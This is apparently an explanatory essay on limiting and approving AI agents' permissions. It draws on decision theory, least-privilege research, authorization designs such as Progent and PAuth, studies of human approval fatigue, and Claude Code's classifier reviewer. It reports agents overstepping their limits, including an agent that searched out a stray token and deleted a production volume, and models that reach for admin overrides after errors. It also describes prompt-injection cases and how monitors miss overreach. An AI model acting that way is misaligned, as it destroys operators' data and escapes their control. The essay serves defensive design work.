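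When an action could cause ruin, Taleb and colleagues advise refusing it or changing it so that ruin is no longer possible. An operator can often make such a change by keeping a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach, though several copies help only if one error can't destroy them all. Once such a backup has passed a restore test, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applies again.

The loss may also fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Buchak argues that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, but that someone choosing for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The argument concerns future generations affected by climate policy, but a car-rental firm whose bookings are stored in someone else's database is in a similar position.

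In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. In the worked example, a 0.9 chance of a sound agent would then count as 0.81, and the chance of a faulty one as 0.19. The trial is then the better choice once x exceeds about 53, instead of 100. The gains from access still count, so even this cautious operator would grant the rights when the possible loss is small.

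### Reasoning from the worst case

All these calculations require a probability that the operator may not know. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. One rule for deciding under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

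The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the maximin rule in a 2006 essay. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, while option B pays $50 or earns you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take B. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limited maximin to cases where the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains from taking the risk, and faces an unacceptable outcome if it goes wrong. The threat must also be credible. Steel's summary of the proposal also includes the condition that the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.

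Some decisions about agents fit these conditions well. A developer might want an agent to have permanent delete rights over the only copy of a live database, to save a few minutes a month. The operator should refuse, because nobody knows the error rate, the gain is tiny, the loss could close the company, and PocketOS shows the threat is credible. The argument is weaker for an agent whose job is to erase expired records from thousands of volumes, because the operator cares a good deal about that gain. The condition that the precaution must work is also harder to meet than it looks, because an agent without delete rights may still destroy the data by overwriting it.

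Sunstein and Steel both worry that Gardiner's conditions make the rule trivial. If an operator can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, any sensible rule will recommend it, and real disputes are about precautions that require some sacrifice. Steel adds that the easy cases don't help us choose which rule to follow in the hard ones. This objection is serious in climate policy but matters less for permissions, where easy cases are common and operators still miss them, as Crane did with his domain token.

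For the harder cases, Sunstein suggests break-even analysis, which needs only a range of probabilities. In the worked example with x at 1,000, the trial beats granting access now if the chance of a fault is above 1%. An operator who believes the chance is between 2% and 30% can therefore choose the trial. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, break-even analysis does not settle the choice, and the operator has to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the company would give up to avoid it.

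As operators collect data on their agents, arguments for precaution that rest on not knowing the risks will weaken, but those that rest on risk-avoidance need not. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the precautionary principle by arguing that it is permissible to give bad outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known. If that is right, a well-measured error rate can justify giving an agent more access, but an operator deciding whether to put customers' data at risk doesn't have to consider only the average outcome.

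### Restrictions carry risks too

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because a rule against creating risks forbids every option, including doing nothing.

The objection applies to agents. If an agent may not delete data, a person has to, and people make mistakes, as the person who deleted TV4's season did. Old customer records may stay on a server for months because nobody has time to remove them, and if a thief copies them, the company can't undo the disclosure. An agent that isn't allowed to shut down a server can't stop an intrusion at three in the morning. Operators can measure some of the harm these restrictions cause, but they can't assume there is none.

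Sunstein also argues that people overlook such risks because they focus on dangers that come easily to mind and tend to believe the world is safe until a new technology disturbs it. An agent that deletes a company's data in nine seconds makes the news, while an administrator who mistypes a command usually doesn't. An operator who has just read about PocketOS may therefore overestimate the risk from agents and forget that administrators can make destructive mistakes too.

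Steel takes the objection seriously and rejects some of the usual replies to it. One is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, but the risks of the precaution may meet that standard too. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision, but that ignores the precaution's side effects.

Steel replies that precautions must be proportionate, which involves two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. A version specifies a kind of harm, how much evidence of it is needed, and what to do about it. Efficiency requires choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

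The rule "if an agent's action might cause irreversible harm, forbid the action" fails the consistency test, because forbidding an agent to shut down a compromised server might also cause irreversible harm.

Some philosophers have instead tried giving the avoidance of catastrophe absolute priority over ordinary gains and losses. Stefánsson argues that any such model either allows a person to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, or leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. An operator who gave absolute priority to avoiding data loss would have to reject any convenience that raised the risk even slightly, including most ways of giving staff access to the database.

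A narrower version works better: "where there is a credible way for an agent to cause an irreversible loss, make the loss recoverable or withhold the permission, unless doing so threatens a comparable loss". A 48-hour delay before deletions take effect usually satisfies this rule. It would not for a volume that was leaking customer data, but the operator can guard against both losses by disconnecting that volume immediately and keeping a copy offline. If a delay and a ban would both protect the data, the delay is more efficient when the agent has a lot to delete. If the agent rarely needs to delete anything and the provider offers no delay, withholding the permission is more efficient. Steel adds that comparing the efficiency of different precautions must not become a reason to keep putting them off.

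*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) ends up close to this position. It defends paying for an option to prevent an irreversible harm later, when regulators don't know how large or likely the harm is, and taking special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. On agents' permissions, Sunstein and Steel would disagree mainly about how much of the strong principle is worth keeping. The Wingspread rule that the proponent bears the burden of proof still applies to permissions that could cause an unrecoverable loss and can be withheld with little disadvantage. For a permission whose worst result is an hour spent restoring a backup, the operator can compare expected costs and benefits.

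Even where the burden of proof applies, it should not be permanent. In 2014 Taleb and colleagues argued that the possibility of ruin justified severe limits on genetically modified crops. Ten years later Sunstein wrote that this example, along with nuclear power, looked "badly out of date". An operator who withholds a permission for a similar reason should write down, at the time, what evidence would be enough to justify granting it.

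## How can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

An operator loses least by withholding the permissions that an agent's task does not need. Security engineers have followed the rule of granting only necessary access, called least privilege, for half a century. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly because a program with little access can do little accidental damage. They also recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it, and checking every access instead of only the first.

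*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes what can happen when a program has more authority than the person using it. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose which file the compiler wrote its debugging output to, and one user named a file in that directory that held the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to overwrite the file directly, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

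An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it acts for one person using somebody else's permissions, like the hypothetical patching agent that cleared firewall logs for an employee outside the IT group. It is also easier to mislead than a compiler, because it takes instructions in ordinary language from whatever it reads. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an email. The agent does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. If it has them anyway, the only protection against an instruction hidden in the email is that the model may refuse to follow it.

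### Why agents strain the rule

The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. Other people can inspect the code to check whether the app needs those permissions. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a service where teams store code and track their work. Once the request arrives, it is easy to state the right permissions. The agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in the user's account. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but the agent has already read text that strangers may have written. The agent loses what it has learned if the harness clears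 the conversation and works out new permissions from scratch, but an attacker's text may influence the new permissions if the harness keeps the conversation.

Some requests don't name the actions they require. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Both the real need for more access and the false one reach the agent as text returned by a tool. An operator who fixes the permissions at the start will block the summary, but letting the agent widen them as it reads may allow it to send the inbox to the attacker.

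### Five levels of access

An operator can narrow access a good deal without fully solving that problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that each tool call needs its own decision, because a broad credential issued at the start says too little about any one action. There are five levels at which to limit the agent, shown here for the GitLab comment:

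| Level | Broad access | Access for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Every GitLab tool | Read an issue, add a comment |
| Tools for this step | Both tools throughout | The comment tool only once the agent has opened the issue |
| Arguments | Any issue | Issue 745 |
| Data returned | The whole project | The text of issue 745 |
| Sub-agents | Everything the main agent has | Reading issue 745, without commenting |

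*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common agent frameworks and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent gets but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised. An agent that needs to delete one file can then delete any file the tool can reach.

To limit a tool's arguments, the operator needs each argument to have a specific meaning. A rule can easily check that the issue number is 745. Rules are much harder to write for a command line, where a single argument holds whatever command the model has written, or for a browser agent that works by clicking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the browser's web requests instead of the clicks, because a request shows what the agent is doing, whichever clicks led to it.

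Limiting the data that tools return to an agent can prevent destruction as well as leaks. PocketOS's agent read a file containing a credential that let it delete a volume. A file-reading tool that withheld keys and tokens would have prevented the agent from getting that access.

A main agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a harness can check without a model whether a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness that also sets a ceiling on access for the whole task before the agent has read any project files. The main agent proposes how much access each sub-agent gets, up to that ceiling.

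### Three designs and one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the test volume `vol-test`, but the agent requests `delete_volume("vol-prod")` because of a mistake or an injected instruction.

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, puts a list of rules between the agent and its tools. For this task the list might contain:

`allow delete_volume when volume == "vol-test"`

Ordinary code compares each call with the rules, so nothing in the model's input or reasoning can change the result. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, including the request for `vol-prod`. An operator can also add permanent rules, such as a ban on deleting production volumes, that task-specific rules cannot override.

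A language model writes the task's policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could exploit this, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval. Progent makes this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. In the email example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account does not. Adding a tool that could email the attacker would also need approval.

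Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. They report that agents remained as useful for ordinary tasks on both benchmarks. In the main tests, they approved every request to widen the rules, to imitate a careless user, so careful approval can't explain these results. The initial rules alone reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

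When Progent blocks a call, by default it sends the agent a message that suggests trying other tools or arguments and asks it to continue with the task. This response suits attacks better than accidents. It helps an agent ignore an attacker and return to its task, but it might also encourage an agent that is trying to delete a volume to find another way. An operator can configure Progent to stop the agent or ask the user instead.

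*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to the service that would carry out the action. Many services now use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an app a kind of action, such as making transfers, without specifying the amount or the recipient. Under PAuth, the paper's alternative, the user signs the text of the task, which goes to every service involved. A model at each service translates the text into a short program, and ordinary code uses the program to work out the exact calls that service should receive. For the sample task, the cloud provider should receive only `delete_volume("vol-test")`. It would hold the request for `vol-prod` and ask the user about it.

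PAuth can also check values that nobody knows in advance. Suppose the task is to pay off a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. The card company returns the balance in a signed record that the agent cannot alter. If the balance is $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 and questions one of $301. Similarly, if a user asked an agent to delete "the staging database's volume", the cloud provider could identify the volume from its own signed answer rather than the agent's guess.

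In tests on 100 tasks, PAuth stopped all 634 altered calls, which included ones with a changed recipient or a skipped condition. The correct calls went through without a question to the user for all 100 tasks when the researchers spelled out every detail, but for only 71 with the original wording. One of the other 29 tasks asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount. People often write requests like that, and "fix the failing deployment" is even vaguer. Because the tests replayed correct calls and then tried altered ones, they are better evidence that PAuth can tell the two apart than that a live agent would finish its work.

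PAuth requires each service to run a model, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task in the tests. MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the permissions that services already offer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes MiniScope as working out which permissions contain which others, then using an optimisation program to choose among the remaining options by cost. A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. If it requires reading one file, a service might offer read access to every file or full control of one folder, and neither permission contains the other. An operator worried about deletion should prefer the read access, and one worried about leaks should prefer the folder.

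Iyer and Babu's design, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, keeps a dangerous tool off the agent's list until the agent needs it and has authorisation. Each tool is labelled low, medium or high risk. In the sample task, `delete_volume` would be high-risk and would stay hidden until a trusted step, such as user confirmation, had recorded approval for the deletion. The request for `vol-prod` would fail before then because the agent would not have the tool, but it would succeed afterwards because the design does not check arguments. An operator would therefore want to combine it with rules like Progent's.

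The design also steers the agent towards safer routes by scoring each possible route to the goal and picking the one with the lowest score. The score is the number of steps plus λ times their total risk, where a low-risk step counts 0, a medium-risk step 1 and a high-risk step 4. If λ is 2, a route with one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so a route of up to eight low-risk steps is preferable.

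Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks, with a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the tools needed next, without regard to risk, let 25% of attacks through. Adding the risk rules reduced this to zero, and the agent still completed every task. Seven real models showed the same drop. But with λ at 0.5, the design blocked half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool, and when attackers could forge the record of approval, their success rate returned to 25%.

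The reported zero is less impressive than it looks, because an agent cannot call a tool that the harness has removed, and Iyer and Babu wrote both the tasks and the attacks. In their benchmark, reading a file also records approval for deleting it, but an operator would want a better reason to allow the deletion.

Removing access works even when the model has been fooled. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran agents on seL4, an operating-system kernel that can confine each program to a fixed set of functions. With every function available, 48% of attacks succeeded. When the agents had only the functions their tasks needed, the kernel blocked all 2,095 calls the fooled model made to functions it lacked.

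Almost all these figures concern attackers, but few of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected involved prompt injection. A missing permission stops an accident as surely as it stops an attack. However, these tests do not show how often a model that writes rules for a task would withhold permission for the particular action that an overreaching agent later chooses.

### Do agents choose the weaker tool on their own?

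Operators could do without many of these controls if agents reliably used no more power than they needed. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task by itself, so an agent never needed the stronger ones. One of those two models, GPT-5.2, was also among the eleven tested. The weaker tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and worked on the next. The researchers counted how often an agent used a stronger tool within five turns while it still had a weaker one to try.

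Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, reached 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one scenario, a user wanted to raise a request limit in a staging environment, and a small model immediately used an administrator's override that skips the normal checks.

Errors made this behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, did so after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, and trying again would have worked, though a human engineer might also lose patience after two failures. Infrastructure tasks, where a stronger tool can do the most damage, had some of the highest rates. The PocketOS agent also began searching for a token after an error.

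Instructing agents to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating reduced their unnecessary use of stronger tools, but helped less once the weaker tools had started to fail. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. In one model, this training cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of stronger tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the task is harmless and the model has permission to use every tool.

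Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of choosing weaker tools, then rewarded them for finishing tasks that way. The rate at which Qwen3-8B chose unnecessarily powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. Despite this large improvement, an agent that still chooses such tools in about a quarter of these cases needs someone to limit which tools are available. The tests were simulations, and Yang and colleagues trained only small models, so larger ones may respond differently.

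### PocketOS with a narrower credential

Crane could have given the agent a token that lasted an hour, worked only in staging, and allowed it to read logs, change settings and redeploy. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests this kind of token, which lists permitted actions and resources. The service checks each request against the list before carrying it out.

This token alone would not have saved the database, because the one the agent found in a file would still have worked.

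| Step at PocketOS | Only the agent's own token is narrow | Every token it can find is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch in staging | No change | No change |
| It decides to delete the volume | No change | No change |
| It finds the token for managing domains | No change | The token has expired or covers only domains |
| It asks Railway to delete the volume | The deletion succeeds | Railway refuses |

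The last step had to fail, and it would have failed only if the domain token had also been narrow. Giving that token a short lifetime might have been enough, since Crane had created it earlier for a different job. Another option is to tie a token to a secret key held by the program meant to use it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested eight cases with such tokens, including a stolen token presented without its key, and the service handled all eight correctly.

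Railway's tokens did not limit which operations their holder could perform. To restrict the domain token to domain operations, PocketOS would have had to put its own program between the agent and Railway. That program would have held the real token and passed on only permitted requests.

The refusal would have left staging broken, and a developer would have had to fix the password. The agent would also have received another error, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, models started trying to use stronger tools after they met errors. The refusal message should therefore tell the agent to stop and report the problem.

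### Wrong and outdated permissions

Enforcing rules with ordinary code guarantees that the agent stays within them, but the rules can be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an attacker's text in a tool result could lead the system to loosen its own rules. Progent's solver now detects any loosening, but this helps only if whoever approves the change is paying attention. The solver cannot detect a rule that allowed too much from the start. Iyer and Babu's design has a similar weakness. If somebody labels a dangerous tool low-risk, the design never hides it for lack of approval.

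Permissions that were right when the operator granted them can also outlive the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a grant. A token can pass every check and still be stored in a file days later, when nobody needs it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related failure, in which an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash and carries out an action several times with one approval. The remedy is to count how often each approval has been used and store the count where the agent cannot change it.

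The conversation is a poor place to store permissions. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which programs that condense long conversations kept, on average, 17% of the user's constraints. They also cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Crane's rule against destructive commands also had no matching control.

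### Blocking work the agent should do

A narrow policy will sometimes block a legitimate action. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured how often this happens when a model predicts the necessary tools from the user's request alone. Limiting the agent to the predicted tools stopped about 93% of otherwise successful attacks, but at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the model had left out. The leanest version, which also checked arguments but let the agent read local data freely, blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks. At that rate, an operator whose agents run 50 ordinary tasks a day would have four or five of them blocked.

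Better models change this trade-off. In a pilot of a newer agent in the same work, no attacks succeeded even without a defence. Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, which is also an old model now. If newer agents already resist the attacks in these benchmarks, restrictions still block some tasks but add less protection from injection. The case for narrow access then depends more on accidents and on attackers who find methods that the benchmarks don't include.

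Restrictions can also interfere less with an agent's work. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each call just before it runs, looking at which text influenced it and whether its effects fit the user's request. Across eight benchmarks, the system completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons. Operators can also reduce interruptions by being strict only about destructive actions. A wrongly blocked deletion usually delays the work by a few minutes, and an agent that can read logs freely will need to ask for help less often.

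### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose one agent tags storage volumes as unused, and another deletes whatever has the tag. A reviewer would find either agent's permissions sensibly narrow, because the first cannot delete anything and the second cannot choose its targets. But if the first agent mistakenly tags the volume that holds the company's production database, the second will delete it.

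*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses cases where one agent can influence another's decision to grant it access, because the principle is applied to one identity at a time. In one of the paper's examples, a finance agent writes the evidence for a release and can open the release once it is approved. A second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to approve the release.

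Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others. Two agents can be linked if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages, but the map includes the link only if their permissions also span distant parts of the organisation. The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit containing both, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. For example, if finance and engineering resources meet at depth 1 and *F* is 1.75, the distance is about 0.22. For two resources with the same *F* that meet at depth 3, within the same finance team, the distance is about 0.014. The operator chooses a threshold, and any link at or above it needs explicit permission.

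The method identifies combinations worth reviewing, and Parisel does not claim that every link on the map is a working route to harm. So far its only support is a worked example, and its results depend on a threshold that someone must choose. It could also miss the two volume agents, because both work on the same storage and the distance between their permissions may be close to zero. An operator would catch that case more easily by asking who or what supplies the list of targets for each agent that can delete something.

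## Who or what should approve a dangerous action?

Narrow permissions can't remove every danger, because an agent that must erase expired records needs permission to erase records. The operator can still require approval for each dangerous action before it runs. The harness then holds the tool call and shows it to a reviewer, which may be a person or a second AI model.

Most products have relied on people to approve actions. Of the 21 production agent systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), 15 asked users for approval during a task. In August 2026, however, Anthropic began making a model the default reviewer in Claude Code. It also published an experiment suggesting that people review actions poorly.

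### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

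The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Engineers call it approval fatigue when people pay less attention after being asked to approve many routine actions. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results, because they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

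The gap is too large to be chance, but the setting may account for some of it. The testers' code and data were not at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. A developer whose production database is at risk may check commands more carefully. Anthropic also makes the product that did better in the comparison. It did not report false-alarm rates for either reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. But even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

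Anthropic's data from real use also favors the classifier but is weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. With the classifier, the figure was 2.4%. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

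Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. An attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a question they can answer, such as whether the agent has understood what they want. An operator could therefore ask for approval of a plan that names any volumes to be deleted, and have a program check that the agent's commands match it.

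### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

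In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. Developers who behave this way should notice a dangerous command, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely did. Either those testers were less careful than the surveyed developers, or developers overestimate how careful they are.

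Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action in the survey without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that chance could explain. But developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

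Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long each developer had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These are correlations in volunteers' self-reports, so they don't show that learning about the risks makes developers careless. But operators should not expect warnings alone to solve the problem.

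### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, they could decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which involved email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

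One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
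| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. The gap between the rule-writers and the group with the model was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

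The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. As a result, they were asked about most of the overreaching actions, and they approved 67% of them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that too.

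A system that refers doubtful cases to a person can still fail, because the person may approve an overreaching action. In the group with the model, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

Yan's participants still blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. It may have helped that their prompts described each action in plain language and that nobody saw more than 18 prompts. But the people and tasks were also different, and blocking an unwanted call to an airport is not the same as blocking a dangerous command. Yan's trial was also limited because it followed a scripted day with no real money or data at stake. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment ended, although the main result held among those assigned at random.

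### When is a prompt worth its cost?

Suppose a reviewer catches a share *c* of harmful actions, an action has probability *p* of being harmful, and the harm would cause a loss of *L*. Asking the reviewer to approve the action then prevents an expected loss of *c* × *p* × *L*, and is worthwhile if that exceeds the cost of asking. The table shows the result when one action in 10,000 is harmful. The first two catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment, and the third assumes a much more careful reviewer.

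| Possible loss | Catches 5% | Catches 13.6% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5 cents | 1.4 cents | 8 cents |
| $100,000 | 50 cents | $1.36 | $8 |
| $1,000,000 | $5 | $13.60 | $80 |

An approval prompt that takes ten seconds of a developer's time costs about 28 cents if the developer costs the company $100 an hour. If reviewers catch 13.6% of mistakes, the prompt is worth its cost only when the possible loss is above about $20,000. Approval is therefore worth requiring before an agent deletes a live database, even if the reviewer is inattentive, but not before it deletes a scratch file. A careful two-minute review costs about $3.30, which is well worth spending if it catches 80% of million-dollar mistakes.

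Unnecessary prompts also reduce the value of the important ones. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times in a session, and five of the last prompts concern actions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss. If the reviewer catches only 5% of harmful actions by then, those five prompts prevent an expected loss of $25. If the operator removes the other 95 prompts, the reviewer sees the five while still fresh, catches 17%, and prevents an expected loss of $85. If each of the 95 guarded against a $1,000 loss at the same odds, removing them increases the expected loss by less than $2.

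The formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a reply, which can be hours if the developer has gone home. It also needs a value for *p*, which most operators can only guess. The guess matters less when the possible loss is very large or very small, because a wide range of guesses then gives the same result.

### How a model reviews an action

Claude Code calls its automated review "auto mode". By November 2026, it was the starting mode for new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Each tool call goes through a fixed series of steps:

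1. The harness compares the call with the operator's own rules to allow, ask or deny. It sets aside any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command.
2. If no rule applies, the harness lets the agent read files and edit most files in its working folder without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and tasks for sub-agents.
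4. If the classifier blocks the call, the harness tells the agent why.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to argue for a bad decision. It also does not receive tool results, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like a prompt injection.

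Hiding the tool results deprives the classifier of relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel job 4127 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing information. For example, the harness now checks whether a developer has unsaved changes to a project before a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier.

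The review has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model reasons through the same material before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning adds little computation overall.

After a block, the agent has instructions to look for a safer approach and not to work around the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked, but the agent keeps working.

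Users can lift many blocks by approving the specific action in the conversation. For example, permission to force-push, which means overwriting the shared history of a code repository, must name the branch. Users can also add restrictions in the conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so it loses a restriction if the harness condenses the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

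PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor, so this classifier did not review its actions. Under Claude Code's current rules, the classifier should block the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name. The Railway volume fits that description. In Claude Code, the agent's search for a token might have escaped review, because file reads usually do. The deletion was a web request, which would have gone to the classifier.

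### How much auto mode misses

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate for overreach of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

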